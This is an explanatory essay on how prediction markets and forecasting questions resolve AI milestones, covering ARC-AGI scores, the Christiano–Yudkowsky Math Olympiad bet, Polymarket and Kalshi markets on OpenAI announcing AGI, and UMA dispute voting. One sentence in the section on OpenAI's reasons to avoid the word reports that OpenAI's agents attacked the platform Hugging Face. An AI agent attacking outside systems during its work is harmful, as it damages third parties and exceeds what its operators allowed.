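In another Metaculus question, "What will be the highest score achieved on ARC-AGI-2 before 2027?", forecasters predict the score itself rather than whether it will pass a threshold. ARC-AGI-2 consists of grid puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of a transformation and applies the same rule to a new grid. ARC Prize (2025) gives both people and AI two attempts at each puzzle.

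The title specifies the edition of the test and the deadline, but "highest score achieved" could cover several kinds of result. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize reported a top score of 24% in its contest, at $0.20 per task, and 37.6% for the best verified commercial model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per task. Traders on a Manifold market about the top score in 2025 noticed too late that the market's title seemed to include any system, while the description referred to a prize for open-source entries with a strict computing limit.

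In practice, ARC Prize is the source of record for ARC-AGI scores. According to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, ARC Prize runs and verifies results on the semi-private puzzles itself. Most other community scores are self-reported results on the public puzzles, so a resolver who accepted any announced score would have to trust whoever announced it.

Even when a score is verified, traders can still dispute what counts as a model. In Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, the creator ruled on February 24, 2026 that a model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would qualify, but also that the score must come "without agents". These rulings conflicted because Claude Code is an agent. A clarification the next day allowed general-purpose software like Claude Code and distinguished it from software built specifically for ARC-AGI.

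The latest median forecast from 755 people on Metaculus was 96.5%, with the middle half of the distribution between 94.4% and 98.3%. The median had been 91.4% in March, according to Longterm Wiki. Forecasters predict the score itself, which avoids a 90% threshold that would give opposite answers for 89.9% and 90.1%. This format would have helped much less with ARC-AGI-3, where scores from the two harnesses differ by 37 points.

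Scores this high are also hard to interpret. Some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles may have more than one reasonable solution, so the last few points could depend on guessing which one the designers intended. A model may also score well because it has trained on similar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly used the test's numbering of colors, though the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor ARC-AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the model had trained on ARC data.

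### What a saturated test leaves open

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Astra has saturated ARC-AGI-3 on the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize, which ran the test, calls this a major milestone but writes, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Press claims that Astra is AGI go further than ARC Prize does. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

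These benchmarks are also a poor test of superintelligence because they don't compare AI with the best human experts. ARC-AGI-3's baseline comes from members of the public whom ARC Prize didn't select for their skill at puzzles. METR measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete, not whether it does them better than the best programmer. FrontierMath comes closest to expert work, but a program checks only the final answer, so the score doesn't measure whether AI can choose a worthwhile problem or explain its solution. None of the three covers surgery, teaching or running a company.

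A high score on one ARC Prize test can be a poor predictor of the score on the next. Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 by February 2026, but when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, no leading model scored above 0.5%. The harness probably caused some of the drop, as OpenAI argued, and Astra had closed the gap by September. It would therefore have been a mistake to treat the 84.6% as a sign of general ability or the 0.5% as a lasting limit.

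A low score can be more informative than a high one. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is superintelligent, and that any superintelligence would pass a certain test. If only 1% of lesser systems could pass, a pass should raise her estimate to 92%. If the test is saturated and 90% of lesser systems can pass, a pass should raise her estimate only to 11%. In both cases, a failure under fair conditions would reduce her estimate to zero.

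## The Math Olympiad bet: one disagreement, two questions and named judges

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) avoids several weaknesses of benchmarks. Its organizers set six new problems every year, so an AI built before the contest can't have trained on them. The contest also has its own graders, medal thresholds and human competitors, who are among the world's best pre-university mathematicians. Contestants work on three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth seven points, and about 8% of contestants win gold.

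### From takeoff speed to a math contest

In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed online with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano expected AI to have large, visible effects on the world well before anyone built a superintelligence. Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt change.

The most direct bets on this disagreement are hard to settle. In the comments on Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky listed events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended first.

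The Olympiad was a narrower subject on which they clearly disagreed and would have an answer by 2025. Christiano's post gives these probabilities for the contests from 2022 to 2025:

| Event | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 8% | At least 16% |
| An AI solves the single hardest problem | 4% | None given |

Christiano and Yudkowsky staked credibility instead of money. Christiano measured it in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they had given to the actual outcome. He treated Yudkowsky's probability of a gold as exactly 16%, and his own was 8%. A gold would give Yudkowsky log₂(0.16 / 0.08), or 1 bit. No gold would give Christiano log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, because both men had thought that outcome likely.

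Christiano would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing the exam, but he committed to a rule in advance. He would treat problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). In those cases, he would use problem 3.

Readers disagreed about which event was more likely. One thought solving the hardest problem would be easier than winning gold, because the organizers don't try to make problems hard for machines. In 2005, for example, problem 3 had a one-line proof for anyone with the right software. Another reader, who had won a silver medal at the IMO and served on the jury of a similar contest, thought gold was much easier. He pointed out that a specialized program might have scored 35 points on the five easier problems of 2015 without coming close to solving the sixth.

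### A market with two judges

A Manifold user called Austin turned the bet into a market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. It resolves Yes if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledges that an AI has succeeded. Manifold manages the market and enters the resolution, but the criteria make the two men the judges of whether an AI has succeeded.

One judge's acknowledgement is enough for the question to resolve Yes. Austin said that if the judges disagreed, he would give them time to confer, then resolve Yes if they still disagreed. This makes a Yes more likely than if either judge decided alone. If each had an independent 40% chance of accepting a borderline result, at least one would accept it 64% of the time.

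The judges had also set different deadlines. Christiano's forecast was about an AI built before the contest. They had based their bet on the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed AI competition that required developers to publish their system before the first day. Yudkowsky had objected to that condition, and he stood by his 16% probability for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". An AI finished in November 2025 could therefore meet Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's. In July 2024 Austin changed the market's title from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025".

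Traders raised several other problems in the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*:

- **Old contests.** One trader wanted to test OpenAI's newest models on the 2024 problems, provided that they had never seen them. Another replied that such a model wasn't "built before the IMO".
- **Time.** Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard in 2024, but the run took two to three days. Some traders doubted that developers could cut this to four and a half hours for three problems.
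- **Translation.** People had rewritten the 2024 problems in a formal language before the AI started, and traders asked whether that was allowed.
- **Grading.** The criteria don't specify who marks an AI's proofs.
- **Silence.** A trader asked what would happen if everyone agreed that an AI had won gold but neither judge made a statement.

Someone asked Yudkowsky how likely he was to rule on edge cases. He replied in the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he expected the pair to work out how their debate had settled, and that he hoped they would write it up in enough detail for the market to use.

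Christiano posted a much more detailed ruling before the July 2025 contest. Only that year's problems would count, and the AI had to exist before July 15. It could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, but a translated problem couldn't be easier for a human competitor than the original. It could generate many candidate proofs as long as it chose one to submit. A company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the one that won gold. Companies could grade their own results, and he said he would accept their conclusion if it looked defensible and wasn't "looking to quibble with 6 points vs 7 points".

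He also decided how to interpret missing information about time. Suppose an AI solves problem 4 almost instantly, solves one of the day's other two problems and fails the third, and the company doesn't report how long the AI spent on the failure. Christiano would assume that the AI had divided its time equally between the other two, which allows 2.25 hours for each, so the second solution would count if it took two hours but not if it took three.

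The ruling couldn't bind Yudkowsky. Christiano conceded that it would be "not crazy" for Yudkowsky to claim victory because of an attempt later in 2025, and that the market would probably resolve Yes in that case. He would have put the probability at 10% instead of 8% if later attempts counted.

Manifold had already decided that the criteria weren't good enough for prizes with cash value. It had annulled a parallel sweepstakes version of the market, explaining in the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that it had created that version "in haste". The ordinary play-money market stayed open. Its price fell from around 85% earlier in 2025 to 45% a few days before the contest.

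### The July 2025 results

OpenAI announced its result on July 19. Its statement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, describes an experimental language model working without tools or internet access. Two days later, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google DeepMind's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
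|---|---|---|
| Score | 35 out of 42 | 35 out of 42 |
| Problems solved | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Graders | Three former IMO medalists, who had to agree | The IMO's own coordinators |
| Reported time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |

The threshold for gold was exactly 35 points, so losing a single point on any problem would have reduced either result to silver. OpenAI's choice of its own graders therefore mattered more than it would have if the model had scored 38. One reader of the announcement suspected that more neutral judges might have docked enough points to put the model just below gold. Christiano did not much mind whether a solution scored 6 points or 7, and that attitude could have decided the bet if OpenAI's had been the only result.

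Official grading of DeepMind's answers largely removed that doubt. But the IMO confirmed only that the submitted answers were complete and correct, and did not validate DeepMind's system or processes. In both cases, outsiders have to rely on the company's account of how long the model ran and how much help it had.

*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on why those conditions matter. A student team that would struggle to win bronze might reliably win gold if it had several days, could work together, received hints, submitted only its best answers or withdrew silently after a bad performance. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose methods the company hadn't disclosed in advance.

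Christiano's ruling allowed some of these advantages, including exploring several solutions in parallel and picking the best, as DeepMind's model did. DeepMind also gave its model a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints about IMO problems, neither of which the ruling mentioned. Someone who wanted a strict comparison with teenage contestants could reasonably object to these advantages, but the objection is weaker for the bet, which was about whether an AI could do the mathematics within the time limit.

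### How the market resolved

The price rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. One commenter on Christiano's post thought the result didn't yet meet the standards of the bet but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another thought it met Yudkowsky's wording about technical capability. Christiano later confirmed that an AI had succeeded, and the market resolved Yes.

Christiano's confirmation was more convincing than Yudkowsky's would have been, because Christiano was conceding defeat. The criteria would also have let Yudkowsky declare himself the winner, so traders who didn't know either man had some reason to worry. One had described the judges as "just random people".

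A real-money market on the same headline was heading for the opposite answer. *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* attracted 929 traders and about $1 million in volume. It would resolve Yes only if the IMO Grand Challenge or a separate competition, the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize. The gold results that OpenAI and DeepMind announced were not wins in either competition, and Yes shares still traded at 0.1 cents afterward.

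### Gold without the hardest problem

The event Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen. In 2025, problem 6 was combinatorics and problem 3 was number theory, so his rule made problem 6 the hardest. Neither company's model solved it. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), no language model found the right answer, let alone a proof.

The 2024 contest had been closer. DeepMind's systems solved problem 6 that year, but because it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, Christiano's rule made problem 3 the hardest, and the systems hadn't solved it. If he had written "problem 6" instead, the answer would have depended on the time limit, which the systems exceeded by days.

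Both questions were reasonable ways to test the disagreement, but they had opposite results. The gold result alone suggests that Christiano underestimated AI, while the other result is more favorable to him. In 2022 he wrote that he was less confident about gold than he was that the hardest, most ad hoc problems would be very difficult for machines, and the 2025 results fit that view.

The outcome also depended on the year's problems. Epoch used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. The five problems the models solved were rated 5 to 25, while problem 6 was rated 50, which Chen calls "brutal". Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. An IMO usually has two hard problems, so the same models might have solved only four in an ordinary year. They would then have scored 28 points, which Christiano estimated is enough for gold in only 10% to 20%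 of years. If problem 6 had been slightly easier, both questions might have resolved Yes.

The second result does little to restore Christiano's credit under his own scoring method. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so strictly there is nothing to score. Even if he had said 8%, twice Christiano's figure, the No result would have gained Christiano only log₂(0.96 / 0.92), about a sixteenth of a bit, whereas Yudkowsky gained a full bit from the gold. A forecaster who gives events a slightly lower probability than someone else needs many of them not to happen to make up for one that does.

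It is also unclear how much evidence the gold provides about takeoff speed. Christiano had written that it might raise his probability of a hard (very fast) takeoff from 30% to 50%. That update makes sense if a gold was about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming than if it wasn't. But he also called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in, and said that a gold without the hardest problem would change his estimate less. By the time the market resolved, one commenter had lost track of which views the bet was supposed to test.

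### Why judges could settle this bet

Christiano settled questions that the market's two-line criteria didn't cover, such as whether a company could mark its own work. He did this before anyone knew the results, so traders could adjust their bets and nobody could accuse him of choosing rules to suit the outcome. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a similar bet, in which a third party would rule only if the two sides couldn't agree. Another Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, had no named judges. It required reliable reports of a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems, under human time limits, within a month of the contest. DeepMind's result seems to meet those conditions too, so the judges were helpful but probably not essential.

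The Olympiad already supplied the problems, the dates, the marking scheme and the score that an AI had to reach, and both companies published their proofs for anyone to check. Christiano still needed a long list of conditions to define a bet on a six-problem, nine-hour exam.

Someone judging whether an AI is superhuman in general would first have to decide which tasks to test. Yudkowsky and Christiano could disagree about the future of AI and still agree that 35 points was enough for gold. They would have no such threshold for medicine, management or fiction, and their different expectations about AI could easily affect what they accepted as proof. If either man's word were again enough, the market would resolve as soon as the more lenient judge was satisfied, perhaps years before the other agreed.

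## Markets on OpenAI's announcement of AGI

A market on AGI can also resolve on the developer's own announcement, without judges or tests. Polymarket and Kalshi both run real-money markets on whether OpenAI will announce that it has built AGI. To resolve them, the resolver only has to establish what the company said. That became difficult in September 2026, when OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" but didn't say yes when they asked whether he was formally declaring AGI.

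### The titles and the rules

Polymarket's rule, which appears in ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), requires OpenAI or "an official representative of the company" to announce by December 31, 2026 that it has created an AGI. Official information from OpenAI is the primary source, but Polymarket will also use "a consensus of credible reporting". Kalshi's rule requires OpenAI to announce that it has attained AGI, with OpenAI as the only source, according to *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing by the crypto wallet Solflare.

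Kalshi has a separate market, with much stricter wording, on whether any company will announce AGI. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the announcement must be official and state explicitly that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Claims of "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" systems don't count.

Polymarket's title, "OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?", matches its rule closely. Kalshi's title, "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?", is about the technology, but its rule covers only what OpenAI announces. Kalshi used a more precise title with its regulator, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). *Designated Contract Market Products* (CFTC, 2024) lists the market as "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" Someone who read only Kalshi's public title might buy No because they believe language models will never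 reach AGI, and then lose their money because OpenAI announced that it had achieved AGI.

On April 3, 2026, Kalshi's prices implied a 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Polymarket's price for the 2027 deadline was 12% on June 3, when total trading had reached about $78,000. That market was small compared with betting on OpenAI's latest model at the time, which The Information reported had reached nearly $10 million.

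Kalshi's prices imply a fairly steady yearly chance, from 2027 onwards, that OpenAI will announce AGI if it hasn't already. If it makes no announcement in 2026, the chance of one in 2027 is 11 divided by 85, or 13%, and the chance for 2028 and 2029 is also 13% a year. Traders who expected AI to keep improving quickly would probably give the later years a higher chance. The flat rate looks more like a guess about when OpenAI will choose to use the term "AGI" than a forecast of AI progress, though prices for distant deadlines are often rough.

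### Hard cases

The rules settle some difficult cases and leave others open. The table applies the wording of each market to five of them.

| Case | Polymarket | Kalshi, OpenAI | Kalshi, any company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive says "we've achieved AGI" in an interview | Leans Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| The company claims "AGI by some definitions" | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| The company announces AGI and later retracts the claim | Yes | Probably Yes | Probably Yes |
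| The company builds a very capable system but won't call it AGI | No | No | No |
| Another company's chief executive says OpenAI has built AGI | No | No | No |

The first two cases have already happened together at a different company. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." Fridman had defined AGI as a system able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion, as Jacobs (2026) explains in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*. Huang pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to last, and he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

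If Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the same answer about an OpenAI model, the only doubt under Polymarket's rule would be whether an opinion given in reply to a question counts as an announcement, since Altman is clearly an official representative. Kalshi's rule doesn't mention representatives. Its contract on the first device from OpenAI's hardware venture with the designer Jony Ive lists Altman as a source, alongside the company and several news organizations. The AGI market doesn't list him, which suggests that a statement from him alone wouldn't be enough there, although the difference could easily be an accident of drafting.

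None of the three rules defines AGI, so a company can choose its own definition. The statement "We have built AGI, as Fridman defines it" would arguably satisfy all three. "By some definitions, this is AGI" is a weaker claim, because it implies that by other definitions it isn't. Even Kalshi's any-company rule, which lists phrases that don't count, doesn't settle whether this one does.

A retraction is easier to handle. The rules require an announcement before a deadline, and the company will still have made one even if it later withdraws it. Kalshi's terms for similar contracts support this reading. Its *AIPAUSE* contract, which relies on releases from OpenAI and three other AI developers and on reporting by *The New York Times*, ignores revisions made after the contract expires. Another Kalshi contract expires early once the event has occurred. If the AGI market has the same terms, a retraction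 a week later would come too late. A correction within the hour would be harder to judge, because Kalshi can review an outcome before it pays anyone.

The rules are clearest when OpenAI says nothing, in which case the market always resolves No. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at … or claim to have AGI* explained that a market needs something the public can observe, so nobody can run one on a system that OpenAI has built and kept secret. The market would also resolve No if a developer finished an AGI but called it an "advanced assistant", however many outside experts disagreed with the label.

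### What OpenAI said about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At the launch press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back in a couple of years and conclude that AGI had arrived around then, perhaps with this model. He thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

According to a report by *The New Stack*, quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), someone then asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*, Brockman also left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI, but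 said he personally thought it did.

There is a reasonable case for resolving Polymarket's market Yes on this evidence. Brockman is an official representative of OpenAI and was speaking at its briefing. If Astra is AGI, OpenAI has created AGI. The rule doesn't require the announcement to be formal or in writing.

The case for No is stronger. Brockman gave a personal opinion, hedged his prediction about how people would remember Astra, and did not make a declaration when a reporter gave him the chance. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* quotes Altman telling the *Sources* podcast days earlier that AGI was "at best" very poorly defined, and that he had been about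 to call it "an irrelevant marketing term". It would be odd to treat Brockman's remarks as the company's announcement of AGI when its chief executive had just dismissed the term.

The case for No is stronger in Kalshi's OpenAI market, because its only source is OpenAI and the launch page doesn't call Astra AGI. There is also a case for No under the any-company rule, because the phrase "the AGI era" doesn't explicitly state that any company has achieved AGI.

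Polymarket's second source, a consensus of credible reporting, gives less help than it seems to. Journalists described the same briefing in different ways:

- Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, attributed the slogan to the company, while the web page's own title had OpenAI saying that Astra "may represent AGI".
- Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported a claim by OpenAI representatives that Astra marked the beginning of that era.
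- Goldstuck's article opened with a "breathtaking claim of achieving AGI" but went on to describe the launch page as more cautious.
- Siegler answered the question of whether OpenAI had said that AGI was here with "yes-ish".

Traders could cite the headlines to argue for Yes and the text of the same articles to argue for No. In June, ClearMarket, which grades the clarity of market rules, had given this market a C because it has more than one source and no rule for conflicts between them. The same weakness had already caused trouble in a Polymarket market on Venezuela's presidential election. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* recounts that the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, so official information and credible reporting supported different answers. The conflict over Astra is milder because everyone agrees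 on what Brockman said, and the only dispute is whether it was an announcement.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He doesn't represent OpenAI, so his view can't resolve the market, and his remarks apparently didn't end it straight away. On September 7, just after his declaration, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) advertised an article on what crypto bettors thought OpenAI would announce before 2027. The headline is weak evidence about whether anyone had proposed resolving the market to Yes, because Polymarket's traders can keep trading during a dispute.

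These markets depend on whether OpenAI announces AGI, not on whether Astra is AGI. OpenAI's Charter, as quoted by Business Standard, says an AGI must be highly autonomous and outperform people at most economically valuable work. At launch, Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step workflows. Those scores are big improvements on the previous model's, but they don't establish that Astra meets the Charter's definition. Polymarket's market would still very probably have resolved Yes if Brockman had answered "yes" to the question about a formal declaration.

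### Earlier questions that resolved easily

Questions about whether OpenAI would announce AGI caused little trouble in 2025. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and the question resolved No with 121 forecasters. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* counted press releases, blog posts and statements from key executives, but only "on release". It resolved No on August 8, 2025, the day after GPT-5 came out. If OpenAI had made the claim two weeks later, the Metaculus question would have resolved Yes while Manifold's answer stayed No.

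Polymarket's 2025 market had the same rule as the current one. Struct, which lists Polymarket trades, shows 1,000 traders and $358,000 in volume, and Yes shares sold for 0.1 cents in the last trades. Altman had said early that year that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but traders evidently didn't think this meant OpenAI had created it.

These questions are easy to resolve because the resolver needs no testers, expert panel or access to the model, and could normally finish well within the 15 minutes that Metaculus allows its administrators. An announcement may also be worth forecasting for its own sake, for instance to an investor who expects it to move share prices. The weak AGI question has been open since 2020 and still depends on somebody playing an Atari game, while an announcement market can give a definite answer every year.

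The 2025 questions were easy to settle because OpenAI said nothing close to "we have built AGI". The wording was seriously tested only when an executive almost said it. A long run of undisputed No answers is therefore weak evidence that the rules will work when OpenAI comes closer to claiming AGI.

Astra would have been harder to judge under looser wording. Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* accepted a claim by a top executive "such as Sam Altman or Greg Brockman". If someone had asked the same question about 2026, Brockman's statement that he personally thought Astra qualified would have come very close to a Yes. One trader on that market wrote that OpenAI only had to make the claim and was "already hinting at it", but doubted that the system would be AGI as many people define it. A trader with that view can sensibly buy Yes without believing that AGI is near.

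### Who benefits from the announcement

Someone at OpenAI will know about an announcement before the public does, and a few people there can decide whether to make one. At Polymarket's June price of 12 cents, $1,000 would buy about 8,300 Yes shares, which would pay about $8,300 after an announcement. The actual profit would be lower, because a purchase that size would push up the price in such a small market. These sums are trivial for OpenAI but could tempt an employee who had seen a draft of the press release.

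Kalshi bars employees of a market's source from trading in that market, along with anyone who has important non-public information about the contract or can influence its outcome. OpenAI is the source for Kalshi's AGI market, so the ban on employees covers OpenAI's whole staff. The ban seems hard to enforce, since The Information reported that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information.

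Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading is bad for traders but good for people who want information, because it makes prices more accurate. That is a good defence when insiders know something the public wants to know, but an insider in this market might know only that the communications team had chosen a date. If that insider's trades moved the price from 12% to 70%, the price would predict the announcement more accurately, but the public might learn nothing new about what OpenAI's models could do.

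Kalshi also does business with OpenAI. *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes the arrangement as OpenAI's first partnership with a regulated betting exchange. After a close ruling on something like the Astra briefing, the losing traders would probably mention this partnership. It doesn't mean that Kalshi would favour OpenAI's preferred answer, and OpenAI may not have one.

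Companies have stronger commercial reasons to use the word "AGI" than any incentive a trader could offer. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term and sees no downside for OpenAI in using it that way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* makes a similar point about Huang, who had declared AGI twice in one year. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, so Nvidia benefits when Astra impresses people.

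OpenAI also has reasons to avoid the word "AGI." A formal claim would prompt comparisons between Astra and the Charter's definition, and it would have come only weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face, when the company was already under suspicion. OpenAI's lawyers also had to care about the word while the Microsoft agreement gave it contractual consequences. Brockman now says it has none, so an announcement could have become more likely without any change in the technology. A trader would be right to raise the price of Yes on that news, but someone using the price to track AI progress would mistake the rise for a technical advance.

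### "Super intelligence" as a political label

In September 2026 governments began using the stronger term, "super intelligence", in the names of agreements. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that Donald Trump and six technology executives had signed a voluntary AI safety accord called the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". A few days earlier the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

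Neither name implies that anyone has built a superintelligence, but both make questions that resolve on that word much less reliable. Suppose a market had asked whether the US government would "officially recognize superintelligence" before 2027. One trader could argue that the accord counted as recognition, and another that it recognized superintelligence only as a subject for policy. If a question asked whether both governments would use the term, the American and Chinese accounts of the same meeting could support different answers.

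News reports would also become harder to use as a source. Before September, an article with both "OpenAI" and "super intelligence" in its headline was probably about the company's technology or ambitions. Afterwards it might be about an accord, and a human or automated resolver that relied on such headlines could mistake political coverage for evidence of a technical claim. The wording of Kalshi's any-company market, with "superintelligence" in place of "AGI", would avoid most of this problem, because a company that signs an accord hasn't explicitly stated that it has built a superintelligence.

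## Disputed markets on Polymarket and Kalshi

If traders dispute whether Greg Brockman's remarks about Astra were an announcement of AGI, Polymarket normally leaves the decision to an outside crypto service called UMA, whose token holders vote on the answer. The more tokens people hold, the more their votes count. Kalshi settles disputes itself.

A Polymarket spokeswoman said that only 0.2% of the site's contracts trigger a UMA vote, according to a May 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*. But by then traders had already disputed more than 1,150 Polymarket bets in 2026, more than in all of 2025.

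### From a proposed answer to a vote

UMA's system is an optimistic oracle. An "oracle" here is a service that supplies facts to programs on a blockchain, not an AI that answers questions. It is "optimistic" because it accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it in time. Polymarket describes the procedure as follows:

1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the answer becomes final and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.
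3. A first dispute opens a new round, with a second proposal and another two hours for challenges.
4. If someone disputes the second proposal as well, token holders debate the evidence for 24 to 48 hours on the chat platform Discord. They then vote for about 48 hours.

The whole process takes four to six days when there is a dispute. Voters choose between Yes, No, "Unknown/50-50" and "Too Early". A 50-50 result pays 50 cents on every share, while "Too Early" means the event hasn't happened yet and leaves the market open for another proposal.

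Votes are secret until polling ends, and people who vote with the minority pay a financial penalty, which DL News describes as a way to discourage voting for obvious untruths. UMA used to accept a simple majority but now requires 65% agreement. If no answer reaches that level, the vote goes to another round.

The winner of a dispute gets their bond back plus half of the loser's. With $750 bonds, a challenger risks $750 to gain $375, so someone with no other stake should challenge only if they have more than a two-thirds chance of winning. But for a trader whose 10,000 Yes shares will be worthless unless she overturns a proposed No, a challenge is worth making even with a 7% chance of success. The bond therefore deters challenges much less in large markets than in small ones.

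### Who can propose an answer

In most Polymarket markets, only approved parties can now propose an answer, although Polymarket's instructions still say that anyone can. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a new version of the oracle that lets Polymarket control who can submit answers, the size of the bond and the length of the challenge period. Token holders approved it on August 6, 2025 (The Block, *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*).

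UMA began enforcing a list of approved proposers on September 5. To qualify, a person needed to have made at least five proposals in the previous six months, with at least 95% of them accurate, so a single mistake disqualified anyone with fewer than 20 proposals. According to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025), the list grew from 37 addresses to 177 by November. Newcomers can still build a record on markets that don't use the list.

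By UMA's own count, incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, compared with August. The mix of markets may have changed between the two months, but a large improvement is plausible. The most common reason for a dispute is that someone proposed an answer too early, according to Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*. Experienced proposers are less likely to do that.

The list probably helps much less when people disagree about what a word means. Anyone can still dispute a proposal, and two experienced proposers can read the same rule differently. "Accurate" presumably means that a proposal matched the final result. If so, a proposer who expects voters to choose the wrong answer can protect their record by proposing that answer.

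Polymarket and UMA were preparing further changes in 2026. In July the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) audited software that connects UMA to a new version of Polymarket's contracts. A first dispute still opens a new round, and the market follows the latest round even if voters later rule on the first proposal. The software doesn't limit how long a market can stay unresolved, so repeated "Too Early" results could keep a market open indefinitely.

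According to the audit, a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can also enter a result through a separate route. Polymarket has overruled UMA on rare occasions, so the token holders' decision isn't always final.

### Did Zelenskyy wear a suit?

Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, usually wore military-style clothes in public after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. On May 22, 2025, Polymarket opened a market called "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" According to Vuk Digital's *When 50+ News Outlets Say Yes, But the Market Says No* (2025), the market would resolve Yes if he was photographed or filmed in a suit by June 30 and credible reporting confirmed it.

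In late June, Zelenskyy attended a NATO summit in what 404 Media described as a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt. Traders who bet on Yes had good evidence. Vuk Digital, which argues for Yes, counted more than 50 major media outlets that called the outfit a suit. A well-known menswear commentator agreed. So did an account named Polymarket Intel, although Polymarket later relabelled it "community run", according to Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today*.

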